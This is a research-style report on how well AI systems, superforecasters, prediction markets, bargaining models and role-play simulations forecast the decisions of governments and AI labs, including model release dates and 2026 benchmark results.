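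This training needs a large supply of resolved questions. Elections and share prices provide plenty, but only a handful of labs have had to decide whether to keep a safety promise. A model could still learn general habits, such as starting with a base rate, from other subjects and apply them to questions about labs.

### How backtests leak answers

Bridgewater's comparison with superforecasters was a backtest, meaning the system forecast events that had already happened while researchers tried to hide later news from it. Backtests let builders test a system on hundreds of questions at once instead of waiting months for answers, but they are easy to get wrong.

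A model tested on a past event may have learned the outcome from its training data, and telling it to ignore that information does not work reliably. Testers therefore choose events that happened after the training data end, but the search tool can still reveal the outcome. Suppose the system has to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for an analysis of Google's stock and finds an article that mentions the price passing $190. This can happen because search engines often misjudge when a page was written, and publishers update old pages.

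The choice of questions can leak information too. If a market on whether something will happen by December has already resolved in May, the answer is almost certainly Yes. A test set of markets that resolved in May will therefore contain too many Yes answers, and a system tuned on it may overestimate how likely change is.

Bridgewater's researchers used a language model to flag leaks, checked 502 cases by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, its Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Murphy filtered search results by date, had a model screen them again, cut off data tools at the forecast date and blocked the websites used to settle questions. A later audit estimated the remaining leakage rate at about 1.5%. Leaks on this scale probably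 can't explain either system's results, although the checks would miss any hint too subtle for the reviewer to recognise.

Bridgewater's system also did less well on harder questions. It made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. These markets are closer than much of the first test to the questions an official or investor would ask about AI policy.

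### Parity on ForecastBench

A live test avoids leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, does this with regular rounds of 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Polymarket, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction site Manifold. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

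In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it either, because a test with limited data can easily miss a small difference.

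Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment than dataset questions, which favour machines that can look up many figures quickly. The result came sooner than expected. Early in the year, Bastani and colleagues had projected overall parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

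The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from these systems, so the institute adjusts for question difficulty when it compares their scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, explains how this works for market questions. The adjustment compares each forecaster's squared error with that of the market price on the day the forecast was due. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. Their Brier score on those was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a later set of questions.

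The comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was equally hard on both sets. Dominus found that forecasters generally gain more on the market when its price is near 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of prices changed their score by less than 0.001. The correction does not cover changes in the markets. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them is harder now and the comparison is unfair to the AI systems. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would give a more direct answer, but no results had appeared by early December.

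### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc objected within weeks. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cheap AI systems can't replace them, but readers can still check its arguments.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who were not at their best. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score is a snapshot from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The tournament evidence showed that teamwork and frequent updates make forecasts much more accurate. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic client job uses at least 16.

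The company also objects to the questions. Half come directly from data series, and some of the market questions could have too. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and another whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Few resemble what Good Judgment's clients ask about, such as a new geopolitical crisis with little data. Dominus' figures partly support this complaint. About half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the outcome was already nearly settled.

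Good Judgment's third objection is that an AI system may do well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. If the best systems work this way, they would be of little use on questions without a market.

The human forecasters also saw market prices, as Dominus points out, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Copying the price shown would earn about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and even copying the newer price from the due date would earn only about 72.3. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6, so copying alone can't account for either score.

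Most entries do not meet even the lower standard. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price they were given. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested separately. Dominus justifies the separate tests on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That works for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison, but people singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the leaderboard, so some of its lead could be luck.

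Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, earlier than other experts or the public did. But one respondent warned that with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass by chance.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rates as a test on government decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they held their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. That is a small advantage on one decision (a forecast of 92% has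 a Brier score of only 0.006), and a forecast of 100% leaves no probability for any other outcome.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus tests AI systems, or "bots", against people forecasting the same questions, rather than against a frozen human baseline. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, and a group of bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the humans' answers. To choose the bot team fairly, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For most questions, it used each team's median forecast.

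Some of the tournament's questions were about choices by AI labs and governments. One was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, and another was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, which it was. The published scores combine these questions with others on subjects such as petrol prices and global temperatures.

The score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the outcome that happened and p is the professionals' probability. In spring 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, the score they would get by giving the right answer about 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. A year later their average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer average of −0.26, equivalent to 69.8% against 70%. The difference was far from statistically significant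 (p-value = 0.935).

The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Choosing good bots for a team also matters, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions each season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans. He now thinks it is close, but he likens the Cups to exhibition matches because they are not controlled comparisons.

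The Metaculus results are a better response to Good Judgment's complaint about a two-year-old baseline than any argument about ForecastBench. On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as a small team of excellent human forecasters. The spring questions resolved within about five months, so the results don't show how accurate the systems are over longer periods.

Someone who already has a human or market forecast may not need to choose between it and the AI's. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, consider a simple combination,

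h = g + λ(f − g),

where g is the existing forecast, f is the language model's and λ is how far to move from the first towards the second. Moving towards the model helps if the model tends to be above the market when the market is too low and below it when the market is too high. A model can do this even if its own forecasts are worse overall. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four fairly weak models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet combining the forecasts improved on the existing ones by about 3%. The models helped most where few people had traded or forecast, which is probably true of many questions about AI policy. Their contribution roughly halved when they saw the existing forecast first. Bridgewater's researchers found something similar on their harder market questions, where giving the market price two thirds of the weight and their system one third improved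 the score from 0.111 to 0.106.

### Conditional questions

The tests discussed so far did not measure skill at conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the question. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person. The institute is working on a new test.

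Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose a system predicts that if one lab delays its next model, its rival will probably delay too. That could be because the first lab's delay would influence the rival, or because a chip shortage would hold up both. In the second case, the first lab could not slow its rival by choosing to wait.

An AI system could try to separate these explanations by forecasting each combination of circumstances, such as a delay with a chip shortage and a delay without one. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The institute's researchers are checking forecasts of this kind in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change a single move and see what follows. It is unknown how well skill at the game will carry over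 to forecasting the decisions of real governments.

### Forecasts about AI itself

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so this case alone does not show that the forecasters were biased.

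In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
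| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

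Todd says his earliest forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. He often chose something between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, their misses are not independent and are weaker evidence than the length of the list suggests. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. In Todd's assessment, leaders of AI companies, whom many people had accused of hype, were only a little too optimistic.

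These errors can carry over into predictions about labs, because many of a lab's choices depend on what its models can do. A forecaster who expects slow progress will tend to predict the next major release too late. They will also underestimate the chance that a model soon reaches a danger level at which the lab has promised to pause or add safeguards, so they may not consider whether the lab will keep that promise. Governments also respond to new capabilities, so a forecaster who doesn't expect one may miss the reason for a new rule.

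Shifting every AI forecast towards faster change would be a mistake. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Institutions can remain slow while the technology moves quickly. Metaculus instructs its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This helps in forecasting whether a ministry will finish a regulation on time, but it has recently been bad advice for forecasting AI scores on mathematics tests.

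Many questions about AI policy depend on both how governments behave and how fast AI advances. Alexander asked two forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, did not accept these forecasts and suspected that the question was too unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. The systems may well be right that two rival governments rarely agree to anything so demanding. But if the systems underestimated how fast AI will advance, they would also have underestimated how much pressure those governments could soon face.

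## Does it help to model the decision-maker?

A forecaster can doubt that the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI without knowing anything about either leader, because rival governments have rarely accepted the close checks on each other that such a treaty would need. Psychologists call this the outside view. It starts from a base rate, which is how often similar actors have done similar things. The alternative is to model the decision-makers by working out what they want, what options they have and who could stop them.

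Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate whether Washington will tighten chip export controls by December. If, hypothetically, 3 of the last 20 announced trade rules took effect within eight months, the outside view gives a starting estimate of 15%. That estimate leaves out the particulars of the case, such as a new official who has staked a career on the rule, which a model of the decision-maker would include. But people can tell a convincing story about motives for almost any outcome, and Tetlock's experts, who knew plenty about motives, barely beat chance. Forecasters therefore need evidence that such a model improves on simpler methods before they rely on it.

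### Turning motives into numbers

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast government decisions since the 1980s with a formula usually called the expected-utility model. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) explains how it works. An analyst places the possible decisions on a line, for example from 0 for unrestricted chip exports to 100 for a complete ban. The analyst then lists everyone with a say in the decision and gives each of them three numbers: their position on the line, their potential influence, and their salience, meaning how much priority they give the issue. Each one's weight is their influence times their salience, so a powerful ministry that is busy with something else has little weight.

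Here is an example with three actors and invented numbers.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 10 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Trade ministry | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Security agencies | 90 | 80 | 0.7 | 56 |

The simplest forecast from these numbers is the power-weighted median, the position where the running total of weight passes the halfway mark. Half the total weight of 131 is 65.5. Counting from the left, the chip makers bring the running total to 45 and the trade ministry brings it to 75, so the forecast is the ministry's position, 40. The ministry has the least weight of the three, but both of the others need it for a majority.

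If a smuggling scandal raises the security agencies' salience to 1, their weight rises to 80, more than the other two have together, and the forecast jumps from 40 to 90. The jump happens at a salience of about 0.94, so near that point a tiny error in the analyst's guess would change the forecast from a moderate rule to a near-total ban. The weighted mean of the positions would rise only from 51 to 57.

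The full model adds bargaining. For each pair of actors, it calculates whether one would gain by challenging the other's position. If A challenges B, A's expected utility is

S_B × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S_B) × U(win).

S_B is B's salience, which the model uses as the probability that B resists. P is A's chance of winning if B resists, and the U terms are how much A values each result. Suppose the security agencies challenge the trade ministry, with the weights in the table. The ministry's salience is 0.5, so it gives in half the time. If it resists, the chip makers take its side because they prefer 40 to 90. The agencies then hold 56 of the 131 units of weight, which gives them a 43% chance of winning. Overall, they can expect to get their way about 71% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43).

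The agencies compare this prospect with leaving the ministry alone, in which case its position may stay the same or drift towards the median. The chip makers do the same calculation and can expect to beat the ministry about 67% of the time, so the ministry faces pressure from both sides. The model also estimates how each actor thinks its opponent sees the contest. In Bueno de Mesquita's newer version, the actors exchange proposals and change their positions over several rounds. The bargaining stops when another round would leave the average actor worse off.

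### Did the formula beat simpler ones?

The CIA tested the model against its own analysts. Stanley Feder, a former senior analyst at the agency, said that the analysts and the model forecast scores of issues before the events happened, and that the model was right 90% of the time. His account appears in an article from the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a senior fellow. Bueno de Mesquita cites Feder's evaluations for an accuracy rate of about 90% in more than 1,700 cases, but admits that most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

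The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that this figure measures only whether a forecast got the direction right. He says the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and was right when the two disagreed. If so, applying the model to the analysts' knowledge produced better forecasts than the analysts made themselves. But the comparison as he reports it did not include a simple rule such as the weighted median, so it can't show whether the bargaining calculations improved the forecasts.

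Academic tests on European Union decisions did include simple rules. Robert Thomson and colleagues collected experts' estimates of each member's position and salience on 162 issues, and Bueno de Mesquita later tested his old and new models on the same data. For nine further issues, he also had data on resolve, an input the new model needs that measures how firmly an actor sticks to its position. The table shows the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with all members treated as equally influential.

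| Method | Nine issues with resolve data | 162 issues without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| New model | 8.9 | 22.8 |
| Weighted median | 29.4 | 28.2 |
| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 22.5 |

The original model did worse than the weighted mean in both sets. Christopher Achen, who worked on the same project as Thomson, found that the weighted mean did about as well as, or better than, any of the complex models they tested. Bueno de Mesquita argues in his models' defence that EU members cooperate and trade votes across many issues, whereas he designed the models for disputes in which actors can coerce one another. He considers 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on closer to such disputes. On those issues, the new model's average error was 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted mean.

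The new model's best result also depends heavily on the estimates of each actor's resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same middling resolve on the nine issues, the average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice the weighted mean's error. An outsider would struggle to estimate how firmly a security agency will hold its position in a private meeting. For the chip decision, the EU results favour the weighted mean of 51 over the median of 40. But an average can fall on a policy that nobody has proposed, which is a problem when the choice is whether to license a particular chip.

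### Acting out the conflict

Green thought having people act out a dispute would work better. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before the government split up the market. The managers had expected something so different that they ignored the results, but the role-play turned out to be right.

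Green tested the method on real conflicts and disguised most of them so that participants would not recognise them. Everyone read the same description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some participants, mostly students, used their own judgement. Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, received the material by email. Other students each took a role and met in groups to negotiate, typically for up to an hour, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

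The first experiment covered six conflicts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of them and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
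| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' most common answer was correct for three. Game theorists with more experience did no better.

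Role-plays can also produce a probability if enough groups act out the same dispute. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. The parties cancelled the contract, an outcome that unaided judgement gave a 12% chance and role-plays gave a 42% chance.

The benefit of role-playing seems to come from the interaction, in which players respond to each other's threats and counter-offers instead of having to imagine them. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and undergraduates to think through nine conflicts from each party's position, without acting them out. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

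### Were the conflicts a fair test?

Critics suggested that Green's first set of conflicts might have been unsuitable for game theory. He therefore chose three new conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists got 39% of their forecasts right on these, compared with 26% on the older ones, but role-players got 63% right. Armstrong checked whether the original conflicts were unusually hard to judge. Compared with unaided judgement, role-play reduced errors by 48% on the three easiest and 50% on the three hardest, so difficulty does not explain its advantage. However, Armstrong's check was not independent, since he worked with Green and four of the six original conflicts came from Armstrong's own earlier research.

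The conflict that Green dropped was about a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products. The game theorists beat the role-players on it, 84% to 76%. Armstrong excluded it because the customers took no part, so there was no interaction between opponents to simulate. Excluding it lowered the game theorists' average in the first experiment from 37% to 28%. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of negotiations, but a lab's board deciding whether to release a risky model is in much the same position as the drug company's board, so the excluded case may be the most relevant one.

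Green acknowledges other limits. He used only eight conflicts and chose ones with readily available information. For six of them, researchers compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, which is easier than listing the options in advance. He also found no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the experiments are better evidence of how well game theorists forecast than of how useful game theory is for forecasting.

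Role-playing beat the outside view by a smaller margin. On the same eight conflicts, experts who systematically looked for similar past cases were right 45% of the time, well above guessing but below the role-players' 62%. The experiments did not include superforecasters with time to do research, who would have been harder to beat.

### What a wargame can show

A wargame is a role-play of a military or diplomatic crisis. One of Green's experiments came close to this, with students role-playing a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq was running short of water, and both were massing troops on the border. Nine of the ten student groups correctly concluded that Syria would release more water. The students had no experience of running a military dictatorship, which suggests that players need not resemble the leaders they portray,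 though this is only one crisis.

Most wargames are about crises that have not happened, so there is no real decision to compare with the players' choices. If language models chose the same moves as human players in such a game, that would be evidence that the models act like people pretending to be leaders. It would still be unclear whether real leaders would do the same. In a 1961 passage quoted by Green, the economist Thomas Schelling made a more modest case for these games, arguing that they bring out complications that no straightforward analysis would produce. A wargame about chip controls could therefore reveal a retaliation that nobody had considered, even if it gave no reliable probability for it.

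### Language models in the role

Green estimates that ten role-plays of one conflict take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description. Language models could play the parts much more cheaply. Asking one model how an ambassador would vote is like the role thinking that failed with people, while having several simulated officials argue is closer to a role-play.

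In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), Liang, Yang and colleagues had models vote as members of the United Nations Security Council on draft resolutions from 1994 to 2024. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o got 92% of the votes right, but about 98% of the votes in the full dataset were in favour. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the success rates for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. Always voting in favour would score 0.33 on this measure, and GPT-4o scored 0.68.

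Its score fell from 0.675 on drafts from before its training cutoff to 0.528 on later ones. The model may have remembered some of the earlier votes, or politics may have changed. The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly whether each draft would pass, without simulating the members. Its balanced accuracy was 0.816 on earlier drafts and 0.828 on later ones. Always predicting adoption would score 0.5. It identified about two thirds of the drafts that failed. The two tasks are scored on different scales, but only the simulated votes got worse on later drafts.

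The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee is a good subject for simulation because its members give many speeches and meet eight times a year. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) describes "personas" of 17 of its 19 members, each a language model with a short biography and access to the member's past statements. The researchers gave the personas the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates, asked them 30 questions about policy, and measured whether the answers leaned towards higher or lower rates. A rule based on the combined answers correctly predicted a rise, a hold or a cut at 69% of meetings from 2022 to 2025. Always predicting a hold, the most common decision, would have been right 47% of the time.

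Always predicting a repeat of the committee's last decision would have been more accurate than the personas. The committee held 32 scheduled meetings in those years and departed from its previous decision at only seven, so this rule would have been right 25 times, or 78%, compared with about 22 times, or 69%, for the personas. The personas may still be useful for spotting changes early, since their index moved roughly nine months ahead of the actual rate. But the underlying model, GPT-4o mini, may have learned some of the earlier decisions in training.

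*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) went further towards role-play by simulating committee members who read economic reports, debated the options and voted. The system correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%), while repeating the previous decision each time would have got 12 right. This is weak evidence of foresight, because language models available by late 2025 could have learned all 16 decisions in training. Helm and others had earlier built personas of members of the US Congress to predict their votes on legislation.

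*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, March 2026) largely avoided the memory problem by using a war that began after the models' training data ended. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March in the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States. At each one, they gave the models news articles published up to then and asked for probabilities on a few questions, 42 in all. The models analysed the leaders' motives but did not role-play as them.

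The day before the first strikes, the models interpreted the American military build-up differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that withdrawing such a large force without major concessions would destroy American credibility, so Washington was unlikely to rely on sanctions or diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the talks and treated the build-up as a bargaining tool. The strikes fit Claude's interpretation, but one event can't show which model infers motives better.

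Across the whole study, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with several actors and ambiguous signals, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict a government's choices. The researchers present their work as a case study, and they chose the 11 moments after seeing which events had mattered. The models may also have seen some later news. One answer dated 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March.

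### Simulating an AI lab

None of these studies simulated an AI lab, so they provide no direct evidence that the method would work on one. Labs would be harder to simulate than the Federal Reserve in some ways. The Fed publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years, and these supplied about a third of the material for the personas. Labs do not routinely publish their internal debates about whether a model is safe to release. A persona built from an executive's interviews might sound right but miss the considerations that settle the decision.

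Researchers could still run the test by having groups of people or language models play a lab's chief executive, safety team, investors and main competitor, and recording each group's decision before the lab announces its own. Model releases happen often enough to build a record within a year or two, but decisions about whether to pause training are too rare. The test should also include a forecaster who looks only at the lab's past release dates, since a similarly simple rule would have beaten Helm and Dassori's personas.

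## How predictable are model releases, and what do insiders know?

Labs release models so often that anyone who predicts a release from some lab next month is almost certain to be right. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 releases between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 15 a month. Predicting which model will come out in which week is much harder, because outsiders have little evidence of the plans that a lab's staff already know.

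### How a lab arrives at a date

Labs say little about how they choose a release date, but they first have to finish training the model and test it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol came out in September 2026, and their training data end in April, according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). OpenAI had to fit any remaining training, as well as testing, into the five months in between.

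Safety tests can take weeks, and a bad result, which not even the lab can know in advance, can delay a launch. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system against attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. A lab also needs enough computing capacity to serve the model to users, while its researchers want the same chips to train the next one. Executives may then move the date around a rival's launch.

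In 2026 the American government also began to influence launch dates. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June for a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch.

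Outsiders can get a base rate from the timing of past releases. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in September. A forecaster in July who assumed another two-month gap would have expected version 3.7 in September, a month too late.

Leaks give more specific clues about upcoming releases. On 23 April 2026, the Polymarket price for a GPT-5.5 release by the end of that day was 93%, up from 64% a week earlier. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) attributes the rise to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. People outside the lab also learn about models by testing them before release. Just before GPT-5.6 became public, the head of one software company wrote that he had been testing it for months, according to *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (Axios, 2026). Job advertisements are also public,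 but they reveal more about a lab's plans for the coming years than about imminent launches.

Many rumours about model releases turn out to be wrong. In March 2026, a play-money market mirrored on the website Mantic was taking bets on when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 would launch. One trader pointed out that the model had already missed expected launches in mid-February, early March and on 9 March. Others were still buying at a price that implied a 78% chance of a launch before the end of the month.

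### The record on release dates

GPT-5 attracted more forecasters than most launches. On Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), 1,229 people made forecasts over more than two years. Their last median was 14 August 2025, a week after OpenAI announced the model on 7 August. On Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), 113 people made forecasts, and their last median was 12 August.

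A final forecast benefits from all the late hints, which makes an error of a week less impressive. Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which is averaged over a question's life. Spreading probability evenly across the possible dates scores zero, and a confident, correct forecast can score over 100. The crowd scored 7.0 on the announcement question and 11.6 on public availability. So for most of those two years, the forecasts were probably only a little better than treating every date as equally likely.

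Traders also had the advantage of forecasting late. In the week of the launch, after hints from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and leaks to the press, they gave GPT-5 a 75% chance of coming out by 10 August (Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*). They also gave OpenAI a 74% chance of releasing a web browser in 2025, which it did.

Polymarket offered a separate contract for each possible release day of Google's Gemini 3. Traders exchanged $13.5 million across 18 contracts, including $9.3 million on the correct day, 18 November 2025, according to figures on the trading site Accrue. That contract's last recorded move was a 35-cent rise to its full value of $1, so traders had priced it at about 65 cents shortly before. Trading can continue after the answer is obvious, so the large volume does not show that traders predicted the date. In the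 GPT-5 contract, for example, the final trades recorded by Struct, another market tracker, were at 99.8 and 99.9 cents.

GPT-5.6 has the best surviving price series. OpenAI released it to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July.

| Date of price | Question | Price | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Public by 30 June? | 74% | No |
| About 10 June | Public by 30 June? | 93.5% | No |
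| 23 June | Public by 10 July? | 47% | Yes |
| 1 July | Public on exactly 9 July? | 13% | Yes |

The April price comes from Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* and the early June price from the market page of the same name, *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?*. The later two prices are in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?* and *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?*.

The 93.5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.87, where 1 is the worst possible. The traders seem to have judged OpenAI's readiness well, since it did launch the model in June, but they did not foresee the White House's request. By 23 June, two days before news of the request broke, they put the chance of a release by 10 July at 47%, so the chance of a release by 30 June could not sensibly have been higher. Their confidence might have fallen because of a leak, or because June was running out and the model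 had not launched yet.

Forecasters predicting further ahead expected GPT-6 too late. In November 2025, the median forecast of 16 people on Metaculus was 9 March 2027, about six months after the actual release. They put the chance of a release before 26 September 2026 at 25%. This fits the wider tendency to underestimate AI progress, but the result also depended on the name, since the question would have stayed open if OpenAI had called the same model GPT-5.7.

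These cases are too few to measure anyone's skill. They are also a skewed sample, because they are the famous launches and websites tend to write about a market when its price is moving. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would take every release contract, including those on models that never appeared, and record its price 90, 30, seven and one days before the launch or deadline.

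### Knowing whether without knowing when

The closest substitute is *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of geopolitical events. It used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026 and identified 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as military strikes and ceasefires. One day before the first news report, the main contract implied a probability of at least 50% for only 56% of the events that traders could already bet on. The figure was 100% for 51 scheduled central bank interest-rate decisions.

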